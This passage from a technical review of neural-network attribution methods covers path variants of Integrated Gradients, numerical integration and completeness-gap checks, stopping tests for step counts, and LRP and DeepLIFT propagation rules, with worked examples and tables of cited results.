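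On the straight line, x₁ is always the smaller of the two, so only x₁ affects the output and it receives all the credit. If x₁ rises first, the output stays at 0 until x₂ begins to rise, and x₂ receives all the credit. Averaging the credit over the two orders is the Shapley-Shubik method, which is the same calculation as SHAP with a single baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either result is somewhat subjective. They object to averaging on practical grounds, because a 100 × 100 image has 10,000! orders and each order passes through partly black images unlike anything in the training data.

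The path matters only where features interact, since all path methods give the same scores for an additive model. Lerma and Lucas describe the scores geometrically for the product x₁x₂ between (0, 0) and (1, 1). The score of x₁ is the area under the path, and the score of x₂ is the area above it. Depending on the choice of monotone path, x₁ can therefore receive any share of the total score, from none to all of it.

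### Paths meant to reduce noise

IG often produces speckled maps for photographs, with high scores scattered over pixels that look irrelevant. An image network's gradients fluctuate sharply from point to point, and IG adds up these fluctuations along the straight line from the baseline to the image. Several methods change the path to produce cleaner maps, but these maps are not necessarily more faithful to the network.

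*Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) tries to avoid points where the output surface bends sharply and slopes are large by moving, at each step, the features whose slopes are currently smallest. In *IDGI*, Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023) describe the method's ideal path as the one with the smallest possible total of absolute contributions.

In the small network at (3, 1.5), this aim can remove an informative negative score. A path that raises x₂ first, while the output is still zero, and then raises x₁ gives scores of (0.5, 0). Their absolute total of 0.5 is the lowest possible, since the output rises by 0.5. IG gives (1, −0.5), with an absolute total of 1.5. Removing x₂ raises the output from 0.5 to 2, so its negative score in IG is not noise. The method also loses linearity when the path depends on the model, because the sum of two models generally has a different path from either one.

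Blur IG starts from a completely blurred image and gradually sharpens it, so it needs no separate baseline image. Large shapes appear before fine details, which is meant to keep fine-texture noise out of the scores.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, apply a similar idea to the difference between the input and the baseline. They use singular value decomposition to split this difference into a sum of simple patterns, each the product of a column and a row of numbers. Spectral IG introduces the patterns from strongest to weakest. A setting between 0 and 1 controls how much the patterns overlap as they are introduced, and at 1 the path becomes the straight line of IG.

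A pixel's brightness can both rise and fall along this path. For a two-by-two image with three white pixels and one black pixel, and a black baseline, the stronger pattern alone raises the black pixel to about 45 per cent brightness, and adding the weaker one brings it back to zero. Spectral IG can therefore give a non-zero score to a pixel that is the same in the input and the baseline. This could help with the blackbird, but the method is no longer an average over monotone paths.

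Kim and colleagues compared these methods with a deletion-type score that is high if restoring the top-ranked pixels quickly raises the classifier's confidence and removing them quickly lowers it. For the network ResNet18, they found:

| Method | ImageNet | Pet breeds | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.104 | 0.238 | 0.122 |
| IG | 0.159 | 0.379 | 0.177 |
| Guided IG | 0.251 | 0.363 | 0.189 |
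| Blur IG | 0.312 | 0.546 | 0.263 |
| Spectral IG | 0.342 | 0.521 | 0.253 |

Spectral IG scored highest of the ten methods tested in seven of the nine combinations of three datasets and three networks. Guided IG beat plain IG in six of the nine, so its advantage depends on the data and the network. Spectral IG also did best on a test that retrains the network after removing the top-ranked pixels. It took about 16 per cent longer than IG per image. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical case for their path does not establish that the scores are faithful. In a small trial on text, their method performed nearly as well as IG only when the patterns overlapped so much that the path was almost straight.

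IDGI leaves the path alone and changes how each step divides its credit. IG multiplies each feature's slope by its movement during the step. Yang and colleagues split the movement into a part along the gradient and a part at right angles to it. The part at right angles does not change the output, so they regard its contribution to the scores as noise. IDGI discards it and gives feature i the share

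gᵢ² / (g₁² + … + gₙ²)

of the output change in that step, where gᵢ is the feature's slope. The shares add up to 1, so the scores are complete whatever the number of steps. Yang and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet photographs with 11 classifiers, and report that it improved IG, Guided IG and Blur IG on three existing measures of attribution quality and a new one.

However, this rule ignores how far each feature has moved. In the earlier investment model, 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, IG gives the leave-one-out scores of 105,000 and 10,000. IDGI gives about 1,254 and 113,746, which reverses the order. The movement that IDGI discards had no effect on the total only because the effects of the two features cancelled out. IDGI also gives credit to any feature with a nonzero slope, even one that has not changed from the baseline. Its scores are therefore hard to interpret as contributions to the output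 difference, even where they produce clearer pictures. Yang and colleagues note that IDGI does not satisfy linearity.

### Paths through observed data

The midpoint between a photograph and a black image is a darker photograph, which a classifier may handle well, but other kinds of data have no sensible midpoint. In the Parkinson's network of Niwarthana and colleagues, each genetic variant takes the value 0, 1 or 2, and the network looks up a learned vector for each value. There is no vector for 0.5, so IG can't run on the genotypes directly. It can run on the vectors, but the straight line then passes through combinations of vectors that no person in the data has, and training has not directly constrained the network's behaviour there.

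Their method builds the path through data from real people. It links each person in the training data to the five with the most similar genotypes, finds the shortest chain from a healthy person to the patient, and integrates along the straight segments between neighbours. Everyone on the chain must share the variants that the two endpoints have in common, so those variants score zero. If no such chain exists, the method uses the direct line between the endpoints. The method preserves completeness because the segments join end to end. It loses symmetry because two equally important variants may change on different segments, and it loses implementation invariance because the path depends on the learned vectors.

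The slopes along these chains were smaller, with an average size of 1.12 against 2.81 on the straight line, and steadier, with a step-to-step variance of 0.09 against 0.87. The two paths produced very different rankings, with a rank correlation of 0.41 and a top-100 overlap of 38 per cent.

To compare the rankings, Niwarthana and colleagues replaced the top-ranked variants one by one and measured the area under the curve of the falling prediction, where lower is better. The chains scored 0.39 and IG scored 0.48. A version of SHAP that draws its replacements from observed genotypes also scored 0.39, so the advantage over IG does not require a path.

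They also ran a simulation with 30 planted causal variants. Average precision measures how near the top a ranking places these variants, where 1 is perfect and about 0.02 is chance. When the variants interacted and the training set had 2,000 people, the chains scored 0.57 and IG 0.31. When each variant acted separately, they scored 0.62 and 0.61, as expected if the path matters only when variants interact. With 200 people, close to the 217 in the real study, the chains scored only 0.19 and IG 0.11. Niwarthana and colleagues conclude that rankings from so small a sample can't reliably identify individual causal variants, even with the better path.

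## Computing the integral and checking the error

For most networks nobody can solve the IG integral on paper, so software estimates it from gradients at a finite number of points. Once the user has chosen the output, the baseline and a straight path, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Choose m values of t between 0 and 1, such as 1/m, 2/m, …, 1.
2. At each t, form the input x′ + t(x − x′) and compute the gradient there.
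3. Average the m gradients, feature by feature.
4. Multiply each average by the feature's change, xᵢ − x′ᵢ.
5. Add up the scores and compare the total with f(x) − f(x′). The difference is the completeness gap.

Sundararajan and colleagues published this version. It takes m forward and backward passes, which can run in batches. Step 5 has to use the same output that step 2 differentiates. If the gradients come from the logit but the comparison uses the probability, increasing m won't close the gap.

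### Where to put the points

The values 1/m, 2/m, …, 1 are the right-hand ends of m equal intervals, so the estimate is a right-endpoint sum. A left-endpoint sum uses 0, 1/m, …, (m − 1)/m. The trapezoid rule averages these two sums, which takes m + 1 gradients. The midpoint rule uses the centre of each interval. Gauss-Legendre quadrature uses unevenly spaced points and unequal weights, chosen so that the estimate is exact for polynomials up to the highest possible degree.

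The table compares the rules on the smooth function x⁴, with baseline 0 and input 1, and on the small ReLU network from earlier sections at (3, 1.5). For the network, the score is that of x₁. The exact score is 1 in both cases.

| Rule | x⁴, m = 5 | x⁴, m = 10 | Network, m = 5 | Network, m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Right | 1.44 | 1.21 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Trapezoid | 1.04 | 1.01 | 0.9 | 1.05 |
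| Midpoint | 0.98 | 0.995 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Gauss-Legendre | 1 | 1 | 1.07 | 1.06 |

For the smooth function, doubling m roughly halves the error of the left and right sums and divides the error of the trapezoid and midpoint rules by four. A bound that Niwarthana and colleagues give explains the first rate. Suppose the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance. Then the right-endpoint sum has a completeness gap of at most

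L · ‖x − x′‖² / (2m),

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance from baseline to input. The same argument limits the error in one feature's score to L · |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| · ‖x − x′‖ / (2m). Nobody usually knows L for a trained network, so the bound says how fast the error shrinks but not how many steps are enough.

The midpoint rule is more accurate on smooth functions because the errors in the two halves of each interval largely cancel. Its error falls in proportion to 1/m², and *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) points out that it needs no more gradients than the left sum.

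Gauss-Legendre quadrature with m points is exact for any polynomial up to degree 2m − 1. *A Polynomial Architecture—Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann—Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to design a network for graphs such as molecules, replacing each ReLU with z + θz², where θ is a learned number. Each such block at most doubles the degree of the output, so the output of four blocks has degree at most 16. Its slopes have degree at most 15, so eight points integrate them exactly. In the experiments, the gap at eight points fell to the level of rounding error. The polynomial networks lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on four of five datasets and gained slightly on the fifth. The guarantee doesn't cover networks with ReLUs or attention, or attributions of softmax probabilities.

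### Why ReLU networks are harder

The last two columns of the table show much less regular progress. The gradient of a ReLU network jumps at the boundary between linear regions, so each slope changes in steps along the path, and no finite L holds across a jump. If a slope jumps by J between two neighbouring points, the error in the average slope can be up to J/m for the left and right sums and up to J/(2m) for the midpoint and trapezoid rules. Higher-order rules need a smooth slope to be more accurate, so in the worst case the error of every rule shrinks only in proportion to 1/m.

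The integral can also be computed exactly for such networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) finds every point where the line crosses from one linear region to the next. One gradient per region, weighted by the length of line inside it, then gives the exact integral. For the small network, this takes only two gradients because the line crosses a single boundary.

The paper counted how many samples each rule needed to stay within 5 per cent of the exact scores. It recommends the trapezoid rule over the left sum, then the usual choice, although the trapezoid rule did worse than the one-sided sums on some images for every network tested. This can happen when a jump falls just before the right-hand end of an interval. The left sum is then almost exact for that interval, while the trapezoid rule is off by nearly half the jump.

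The exact method requires about 14,000 gradients per image for large models, according to *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (Swain and Singhi, 2024). It also does not apply to networks with attention or layer normalisation, so most users still approximate the integral by sampling.

### How many steps

In 2017 Sundararajan and colleagues reported that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum of the attributions within 5 per cent of the output difference. They used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation model, which they described as highly non-linear. They advised developers to check the sum and use more steps if it was too far from the output difference.

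In more recent measurements, the number of steps needed varies even more widely. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for inspecting graph-based models of the Earth system, recovered 99.42 per cent of a change in predicted temperature with only four steps, and recommends eight for users with a local graphics processor. Language models need far more steps, and *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tried nine settings from 100 to 1,500. The gap changed little beyond about 500 steps for Falcon, Llama and Mistral models, but a Qwen model converged more slowly, so the researchers used 1,000 steps for it.

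Image classifiers vary too. For Inception V3, Swain and Singhi measured an average gap of 37 per cent of the output difference at 32 samples, 17 per cent at 64 and 6.6 per cent at 128, which still missed the 5 per cent target. Many papers that compare attribution methods run IG with 50 steps. If the network behaves like Inception V3, IG may score poorly there partly because its integral is inaccurate.

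The average gap can also be small when some inputs have large gaps. *Chemical Substructure Representations for Hierarchical Learning in Metal-Organic Frameworks* (2026) applied IG to two networks that predict a property of porous crystals. At 256 steps, between 96 and 99 per cent of the attributions had a gap below 5 per cent, and at 512 steps more than 99 per cent did. In *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), the largest gap for ordinary IG on a dataset with 6,941 features was about 211,000 times the smallest. A step count that is high enough for a typical input can therefore be too low for another, so users have to check the gap for each attribution.

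The percentage can mislead when the output difference is close to zero, because dividing by a tiny number makes a harmless error look large. The crystal study guards against this by setting a small fixed minimum for the divisor. Another safeguard is to report the absolute gap as well.

### What the gap measures

Feng and colleagues prove that the completeness gap of a right-endpoint sum equals the numerical error of a single integral. As in the previous section, let g(t) be the output at x′ + t(x − x′). The proof is short:

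1. The sum of the estimated scores is Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ, with the slopes taken at t = k/m.
2. Adding over the features first and using the chain rule turns this into (1/m) Σₖ g′(k/m).
3. That is the right-endpoint estimate of the integral of g′ from 0 to 1, whose exact value is f(x) − f(x′).

The gap is therefore the error in integrating g′, the rate at which the output changes along the path. The proof assumes a continuously differentiable function, but the rearrangement works for any integration rule that uses the same points and weights for every feature.

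IG, however, computes one integral per feature, and the gap is only the sum of their errors. Errors with opposite signs cancel. Take the function

F = x₁² − x₂² + 1.5x₃

at (1, 1, 1) with baseline (0, 0, 0). The exact IG scores are (1, −1, 1.5). The slopes along the path are 2t, −2t and 1.5, and the right-endpoint sum gives (1 + 1/m, −1 − 1/m, 1.5):

| m | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
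| 1 | 2 | −2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.25 | −1.25 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Exact | 1 | −1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

The gap is zero at every m because g′ is constant at 1.5, and any rule integrates a constant exactly. Yet at m = 1 the signed ranking wrongly puts x₁ above x₃, and ranking by absolute score puts both x₁ and x₂ above x₃.

The midpoint rule gives the exact scores with a single point here, since it is exact for slopes that change linearly. For other functions, it can also give wrong scores with a gap of zero. For x₁³ − x₂³ + 0.9x₃ at the same input, the exact scores are (1, −1, 0.9), but one midpoint gives (0.75, −0.75, 0.9), so the order is again wrong although the gap is again zero.

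Swain and Singhi use the triangle inequality to show that the gap is a lower bound on the sum of the features' absolute errors. A large gap therefore proves that some scores are wrong, but errors can also cancel and leave a small gap. Even when the errors don't cancel, a small gap can be enough to change the ranking. If the output rises by 10, a gap of 5 per cent is 0.5, which could swap two features with scores of 0.7 and 0.4.

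### Stable rankings with large gaps

Token rankings can also be stable while the gap remains large. *XU-RS* (Achara, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) explains the uncertainty score, between 0 and 1, that a language-model classifier gives with its answer. It uses Expected Gradients, a variant of IG that averages over randomly drawn baselines and random points on the path. On four test questions, the paper compares token rankings from different numbers of samples. With other prompts as baselines, the median rank correlation was 0.995, but the median gap was 0.065, well above the paper's limit of 0.01. With a baseline of zeros, the rank correlation was 0.984 and the gap was 0.64.

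The scores could not be read as shares of the uncertainty, but someone who looked only at the order of the tokens would not have noticed a problem. The order may well have been right, since the ranking uses absolute scores and tokens with very different scores keep their order despite considerable error.

Achara and colleagues then switched to ordinary IG with dense, regular sampling. For baselines made from matching prompts, the largest gap fell to about 0.00001. For one question they averaged over 128 baselines, using 512 points for 123 of them and 2,048 for the five that needed more. This took 73,216 gradients, compared with 262,144 if every baseline had used 2,048 points. They checked the gap for each baseline before averaging, because positive and negative gaps can cancel in the average.

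Their experiments also show that scores can add up to the wrong difference. One baseline was the same question without a decisive test result. To interpolate between the two prompts, the researchers had to make them the same length and keep the original prompt's position settings. With both prompts processed normally, adding the test result lowered the model's uncertainty by 0.479. Against the adjusted baseline, uncertainty rose by 0.003. The IG scores added up to almost exactly this rise instead of the 0.479 drop the researchers had set out to explain. Researchers could detect this problem without computing attributions by running the network on the baseline before and after such adjustments.

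### Adaptive sampling

Evenly spaced points waste computation where the gradient barely changes. Niwarthana and colleagues note that moving along a fixed path at a different speed leaves the exact integral unchanged, so a user can place more points where the gradient changes quickly and still estimate the same IG scores. The user then weights each gradient by the length of the interval it represents.

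RiemannOpt, the method of Swain and Singhi, chooses the points in advance for a whole dataset. It starts from an approximate error bound for the left sum,

½ · Σ |rate of change of the slope| · (interval length)².

The method estimates the rate of change from 200 images with 128 samples each, averages it over the pixels, and searches for the points that make the bound smallest. With many points, the best placement is twice as dense where the slope changes four times as fast. For IG on Inception V3, the fastest change comes about a tenth of the way from black to full brightness, when the picture becomes bright enough for the network to detect. The preparation takes about as much computation as explaining the 200 images, and every later image uses the same points.

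The table gives the average gap as a fraction of the output difference:

| Method | 16 samples | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.708 | 0.374 | 0.166 | 0.066 |
| IG with RiemannOpt | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.123 | 0.065 |
| Blur IG | 0.886 | 0.554 | 0.268 | 0.114 |
| Blur IG with RiemannOpt | 0.269 | 0.123 | 0.058 | 0.041 |
| Guided IG | 0.786 | 0.788 | 0.725 | 0.612 |
| Guided IG with RiemannOpt | 0.666 | 0.731 | 0.711 | 0.610 |

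Blur IG gains the most from choosing the sample points. With 16 chosen points it matches 64 evenly spaced ones, the fourfold saving that Swain and Singhi report. They also report improvements of up to 20 per cent in insertion scores, which measure how quickly the class score rises as the top-ranked pixels return to the image. For plain IG the gain is large at 16 samples and gone by 128, so a user who can run 128 has little reason to choose the points. Guided IG stays far from completeness at every sample count. Its path depends on where the samples fall, so adding samples changes the path as well as the accuracy.

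Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, adapt the points to each image. They run the network at evenly spaced points to see where the output rises, then compute more gradients where it rises fastest. In one example, 31 of 50 points fell in the first fifth of the path. On another image, 50 adaptive points gave a map as good as the one from 600 evenly spaced points.

That saving applies to their own method, IDG, which multiplies each gradient by the rate at which the output is changing along the path. This is meant to give less weight to stretches where the output has levelled off, but the result is no longer IG. Walker and colleagues state that IDG keeps completeness under certain assumptions, but a simple case contradicts this. For f(x) = x/2 between 0 and 1, IDG multiplies the slope of ½ by the rate of ½ to give a score of 0.25, while the output rises by 0.5.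 A completeness gap therefore can't be used to check IDG numerically.

For plain IG, adaptive sampling raised the insertion score on a ResNet-101 image classifier from 0.513 to 0.532 (higher is better). It lowered the deletion score, which tracks the class probability as the top-ranked pixels are removed, from 0.167 to 0.146 (lower is better). Walker and colleagues call the effect on IG minor. Placing points by the rise in the output also has the same weakness as the completeness gap. If the effects of two features cancel over part of the path, the output stays flat there and the method may take no samples, even though both features accumulate large scores. RiemannOpt avoids this by using the slopes of individual features.

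### When the ranking settles

In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) measured how many steps a ranking needs. They divided IG scores among the chains of neurons that lead from input to output. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, they followed the 16,384 chains from one neuron to the output for the digit 3, using 1,012 images of that digit. They then compared the top chains at each step count with those at 512 steps.

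At 64 steps, the top-k overlap was above 0.9 on the vast majority of images for k = 10, 100 and 1,000. The completeness gap was below 1 per cent of the output difference at every setting, including the lowest, eight steps. But at eight steps, every chain scored exactly zero on 179 of the images, because no sample fell on the part of the path where the neuron was active. The overlap figures exclude such images.

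The result for 64 steps does not hold for larger networks. For ViT-B/16, an image classifier with attention, Liu and colleagues needed 512 steps to reduce the gap for one class to 0.2 per cent, from 1.8 per cent at 128 steps. The gap for another class was still 1.1 per cent at 512 steps. These gaps were calculated from scores averaged over a class, so the gaps for single images may be larger.

### A stopping test

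Since neither the gap nor a stable ranking is enough alone, a user can keep doubling m until both settle:

1. Decide in advance on k, on signed or absolute scores, and on the largest acceptable gap.
2. Compute the scores with a modest number of steps, such as 32.
3. Double m and compute the scores again.
4. Stop when the gap is small enough and the top-k set has stayed the same through two doublings in a row. If the order within the set matters, require that to stay the same too.

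The test requires two doublings because results can agree by coincidence after one. In the first table, the right-endpoint sum has not converged for the small network, since the scores add up to 0.6 and the output is 0.5, yet x₁ scores 1.2 at both m = 5 and m = 10. For F, the gap is uninformative, but the top feature changes from x₁ at m = 1 to a tie at m = 2 and then to x₃ at m = 4. The test therefore continues to m = 16, when x₃ has stayed first through two doublings.

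When the number of steps doubles from m to 2m, the right-endpoint and trapezoid rules reuse all their earlier points and need only m new gradients. The midpoint rule can't reuse any, so it needs 2m new gradients, but all its rounds together still take less than twice as many gradients as the last round alone.

Studies suggest some thresholds. Achara and colleagues required a median gap of at most 0.01 and a maximum of 0.05 on their scale of 0 to 1, a rank correlation of at least 0.95, and an overlap of at least 0.8 among the top 20 tokens. They describe these limits as working choices, not guarantees, and reporting the exact top five requires a stricter overlap than 0.8. The crystal study counts a score as stable if it changes by no more than about 5 per cent between step counts.

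If the gap stops shrinking as m grows, the cause may be numerical precision. In one of Achara and colleagues' calculations, a Llama model returned unusable values in one 16-bit number format and normal values in another. If the gap is small but the top-k set keeps changing, the scores on either side of the cut-off are probably almost equal. When the scores of the tenth and eleventh features differ by less than they change between rounds, the user can report the features as tied or move the cut-off to where the scores are further apart.

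## Layer-wise relevance propagation: applying and choosing the rules

IG can require hundreds of gradient computations for a single input, while LRP requires one forward pass and one backward pass. LRP also needs no path or step count, but the user has to choose a propagation rule for each layer. This choice can change the feature ranking, much as the choice of baseline can for IG.

### The backward pass

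Suppose neuron j multiplies its inputs aᵢ by weights wᵢⱼ and adds a bias bⱼ. Input i contributes cᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ, and the sum before the ReLU is zⱼ = Σᵢcᵢⱼ + bⱼ. The simplest rule from Bach and colleagues, now known as LRP-0, works like this:

1. Run the network on the input and store the activation of every neuron.
2. Set the relevance of the chosen output neuron to its value, usually the logit, and that of the other output neurons to zero.
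3. Split the relevance Rⱼ of each neuron in proportion to the contributions, so that input i receives (cᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ.
4. For each neuron in the layer below, add up what it receives from all the neurons above it. The sum is its relevance.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the relevance reaches the input features.

Without biases, the shares cᵢⱼ / zⱼ add up to 1, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. A bias takes a share of bⱼ / zⱼ, which never reaches the features. For example, a neuron with inputs (1, 2) and weights (3, −1) has contributions of 3 and −2. With a bias of 1, z is 2. If the relevance is also 2, the inputs receive 3 and −2, and the bias absorbs 1. With a bias of −0.5, z is 0.5. If the relevance is also 0.5, the inputs still receive 3 and −2, which total 1, so the bias adds 0.5 to the relevance passed down. Bach and colleagues note that the user can divide the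 bias's share among the inputs to restore the total.

Shares can also become very large. If the contributions are 3 and −2.9, z is only 0.1, and a relevance of 1 is split into shares of 30 and −29. Adding a small constant ε, called a stabilizer, to the denominator limits this but also absorbs some relevance. With ε = 0.1, this neuron passes on half of its relevance, while a neuron with z = 10 passes on 99 per cent.

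A rule can conserve total relevance and still produce misleading scores. Bach and colleagues give the example of splitting relevance in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. Every feature then gets the same sign as the output, so evidence against a class looks like evidence for it.

### The main rules

The table applies the main rules to the same neuron, with inputs (1, 2), weights (3, −1), no bias and a relevance of 1. A superscript ⁺ replaces negative numbers with zero, and ⁻ replaces positive ones with zero. Every sum except the one for w² also includes any bias.

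| Rule | Share for input i | Scores | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | cᵢⱼ / zⱼ | 3, −2 | Simple functions, such as the last layers |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | cᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε), or zⱼ − ε if zⱼ is negative | 1.5, −1 | Fully connected layers near the output |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | aᵢ(wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺) / Σₖaₖ(wₖⱼ + γwₖⱼ⁺) | 1.5, −0.5 | Convolutional layers |
| αβ, α = 2, β = 1 | α · cᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖcₖⱼ⁺ − β · cᵢⱼ⁻ / Σₖcₖⱼ⁻ | 2, −1 | Convolutional layers |
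| z+ | cᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖcₖⱼ⁺ | 1, 0 | Convolutional layers, or a first attempt |
| w² | wᵢⱼ² / Σₖwₖⱼ² | 0.9, 0.1 | First layer, if inputs can be any real number |

Samek, Arras and colleagues explain these uses in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*. LRP-0 treats positive and negative contributions alike, which produces noisy scores in deep networks. LRP-ε reduces the relevance that passes through neurons whose contributions nearly cancel. The positive and negative effects of individual pixels are hard to separate in convolutional layers, so LRP-γ and the αβ rule can give more weight to positive contributions. The z+ rule is the αβ rule with α = 1 and β = 0, and LRP-γ approaches it as γ grows. Samek and colleagues suggest the z+ rule as a default for the hidden layers of an unfamiliar ReLU network because it has no parameters to tune.

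The w² rule ignores the input values. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it in the first layer of agents that receive images. For pixels whose values range from l to h, Samek and colleagues list the zB rule, which replaces cᵢⱼ with cᵢⱼ − l·wᵢⱼ⁺ − h·wᵢⱼ⁻. If the inputs of the example neuron can range from 0 to 3, the scores are (0.75, 0.25). Both rules can give relevance to a black pixel with the value 0, whereas LRP-0 always gives it none.

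The αβ rule has two conventions that are easy to confuse. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) uses α − β = 1, as in the table. Bach and colleagues add the two terms instead of subtracting them and require α + β = 1, so the rule with α = 2 and β = 1 in the first convention has β = −1 in theirs. Entering β = 1 into their formula by mistake gives the inputs relevances of (2, 1), which add up to 3, and the second has the wrong sign. The second fraction also becomes zero divided by zero when a neuron has no negative contributions. If the software sets it to zero, a rule with α = 2 doubles the neuron's relevance.

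The rules can also disagree about which feature comes first. Take the function

ReLU(3a − c) + ReLU(2b)

at a = 1, b = 1 and c = 2, where the output is 3:

| Method | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 3 | 2 | −2 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 1.5 | 2 | −0.5 |
| z+ | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out, replacing with zero | 1 | 2 | −2 |

LRP-0 ranks a first by signed score. LRP-γ and z+ rank b first, as leave-one-out does. But z+ gives c a score of zero, even though removing c raises the output by 2.

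### Why LRP-0 equals gradient × input

In a ReLU network, LRP-0 gives the same scores as gradient × input. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) derives this for linear layers, and adding the ReLUs takes one more observation:

1. The relevance of the output neuron is f. This equals its value times the slope of f with respect to itself, which is 1.
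2. Suppose that every neuron j in some layer has relevance aⱼ · ∂f/∂aⱼ. If the neuron is active, aⱼ = zⱼ, so zⱼ cancels and input i receives aᵢwᵢⱼ · ∂f/∂aⱼ. If it is inactive, it has no relevance to pass on, and no gradient passes through it either.
3. By the chain rule, the amounts that input i receives add up to aᵢ · ∂f/∂aᵢ. The same formula therefore holds in the layer below, and so on down to the features, whose scores are xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ.

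Computing LRP-0 as gradient × input needs no stabilizer, because zⱼ cancels and no division remains. Ancona and colleagues state the equivalence for LRP-ε, but it is exact only when ε is zero. For the example neuron, gradient × input gives (3, −2), while LRP-ε with ε = 1 gives (1.5, −1).

The equivalence also fails for other activation functions. For tanh, LRP-0 uses tanh(z) / z, while the gradient uses the slope at z. Ancona and colleagues identify tanh(z) / z as the average slope between 0 and z. Because a sigmoid returns ½ at zero, the corresponding ratio isn't an average slope, and they use this to explain why LRP-ε differs from other methods for sigmoids.

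Applying LRP-0 to every layer of a ReLU network gives the same ranking as gradient × input, including its errors when the output has levelled off. LRP can produce a different ranking only if at least one layer uses another rule.

### DeepLIFT

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) introduced DeepLIFT, which also works backward through the layers but compares a run of the network on the actual input with a run on a reference input. The reference plays the same role as the baseline in IG. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) describes the reference as either a default image or one the user chooses using knowledge of the subject.

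DeepLIFT replaces the slope of each activation function with a ratio of changes between the two runs. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes its Rescale rule, which divides the change in the function's output by the change in its input. DeepLIFT combines these ratios with the weights by a kind of chain rule, then multiplies the result by each feature's change from the reference to get that feature's score. The scores add up to the difference between the two outputs.

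The earlier saturation example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), shows the difference from a gradient. As x goes from 0 to 2, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, so the ratio of output change to input change is ½. The two minus signs in the function cancel, so the score is ½ · 2 = 1, the full rise in the output. Gradient × input and LRP-0 both give 0 at x = 2.

Biases are the same in both runs and cancel out, so DeepLIFT never gives them a score. This matters near a threshold. As x rises from 9.9 to 10.1, the output of ReLU(x − 10) rises from 0 to 0.1. The gradient × input score for x jumps from 0 to 10.1, with −10 left for the bias at x = 10.1. With a reference of 0, the DeepLIFT score for x rises from 0 to 0.1.

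Ancona and colleagues describe DeepLIFT as a single-step approximation of IG. They also show that it matches LRP-ε with ε set to zero if the reference input is zero, the network has no biases and every activation function maps zero to zero. They found that DeepLIFT differs from IG and gives meaningless results in recurrent networks that multiply activations.

### Two networks for one function

Gradient × input depends only on the function, so in ReLU networks LRP-0 is implementation invariant. Most other rules are not. The two equivalent networks from Sundararajan and colleagues show this at the input (3, 1), where both return 1:

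| Method | ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) | ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)) |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0, biases absorb their share | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
| LRP-0, each bias's share divided equally among its neuron's inputs | 2.5, −1.5 | 2, −1 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 1.50, −0.25 | 1.60, −0.33 |
| z+ | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule, reference (0, 0) | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| IG, baseline (0, 0) | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |

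For LRP-γ in the first network, the output neuron has contributions of 3 and −1 and a bias of −1. Doubling the positive contribution gives 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, so the features receive 6/4 and −1/4. In the second network, the output neuron has contributions of 2 and −1, which become 4 and −1, so its inputs receive 4/3 and −1/3. The neuron ReLU(x₁ − 1) splits its 4/3 between x₁ and its bias. Doubling the positive contribution there gives 6 − 1 = 5, so x₁ receives 6/5 of 4/3, or 1.6.

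LRP-0 gives the same scores for both networks only if the relevance assigned to the biases is left out of the input scores. Dividing that relevance among the inputs makes the scores add up to the output of 1, but the scores then depend on which neuron contains the bias.

Sundararajan and colleagues explain the failure of LRP and DeepLIFT by the fact that ratios of finite changes do not obey the chain rule. The intermediate changes cancel along a single chain of neurons, but the rule fails when several inputs meet in one neuron, because that neuron's ratio reflects all of them changing together.

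The z+ rule treats this pair of networks alike, but it isn't invariant in general. For non-negative features, the network ReLU(ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁)) returns x₂. At (1, 1), z+ passes all of the output's relevance, which is 1, to the neuron that computes x₁ + x₂, and that neuron splits it evenly. So x₁ gets a score of 0.5, although it never affects the output. Sarpong and Commey mention that some rules give relevance to such features. They also suggest that the standard rules are implementation invariant for certain architectures, but LRP-γ, a standard rule, fails here on networks made only of sums and ReLUs.

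### Rewriting a network before applying LRP

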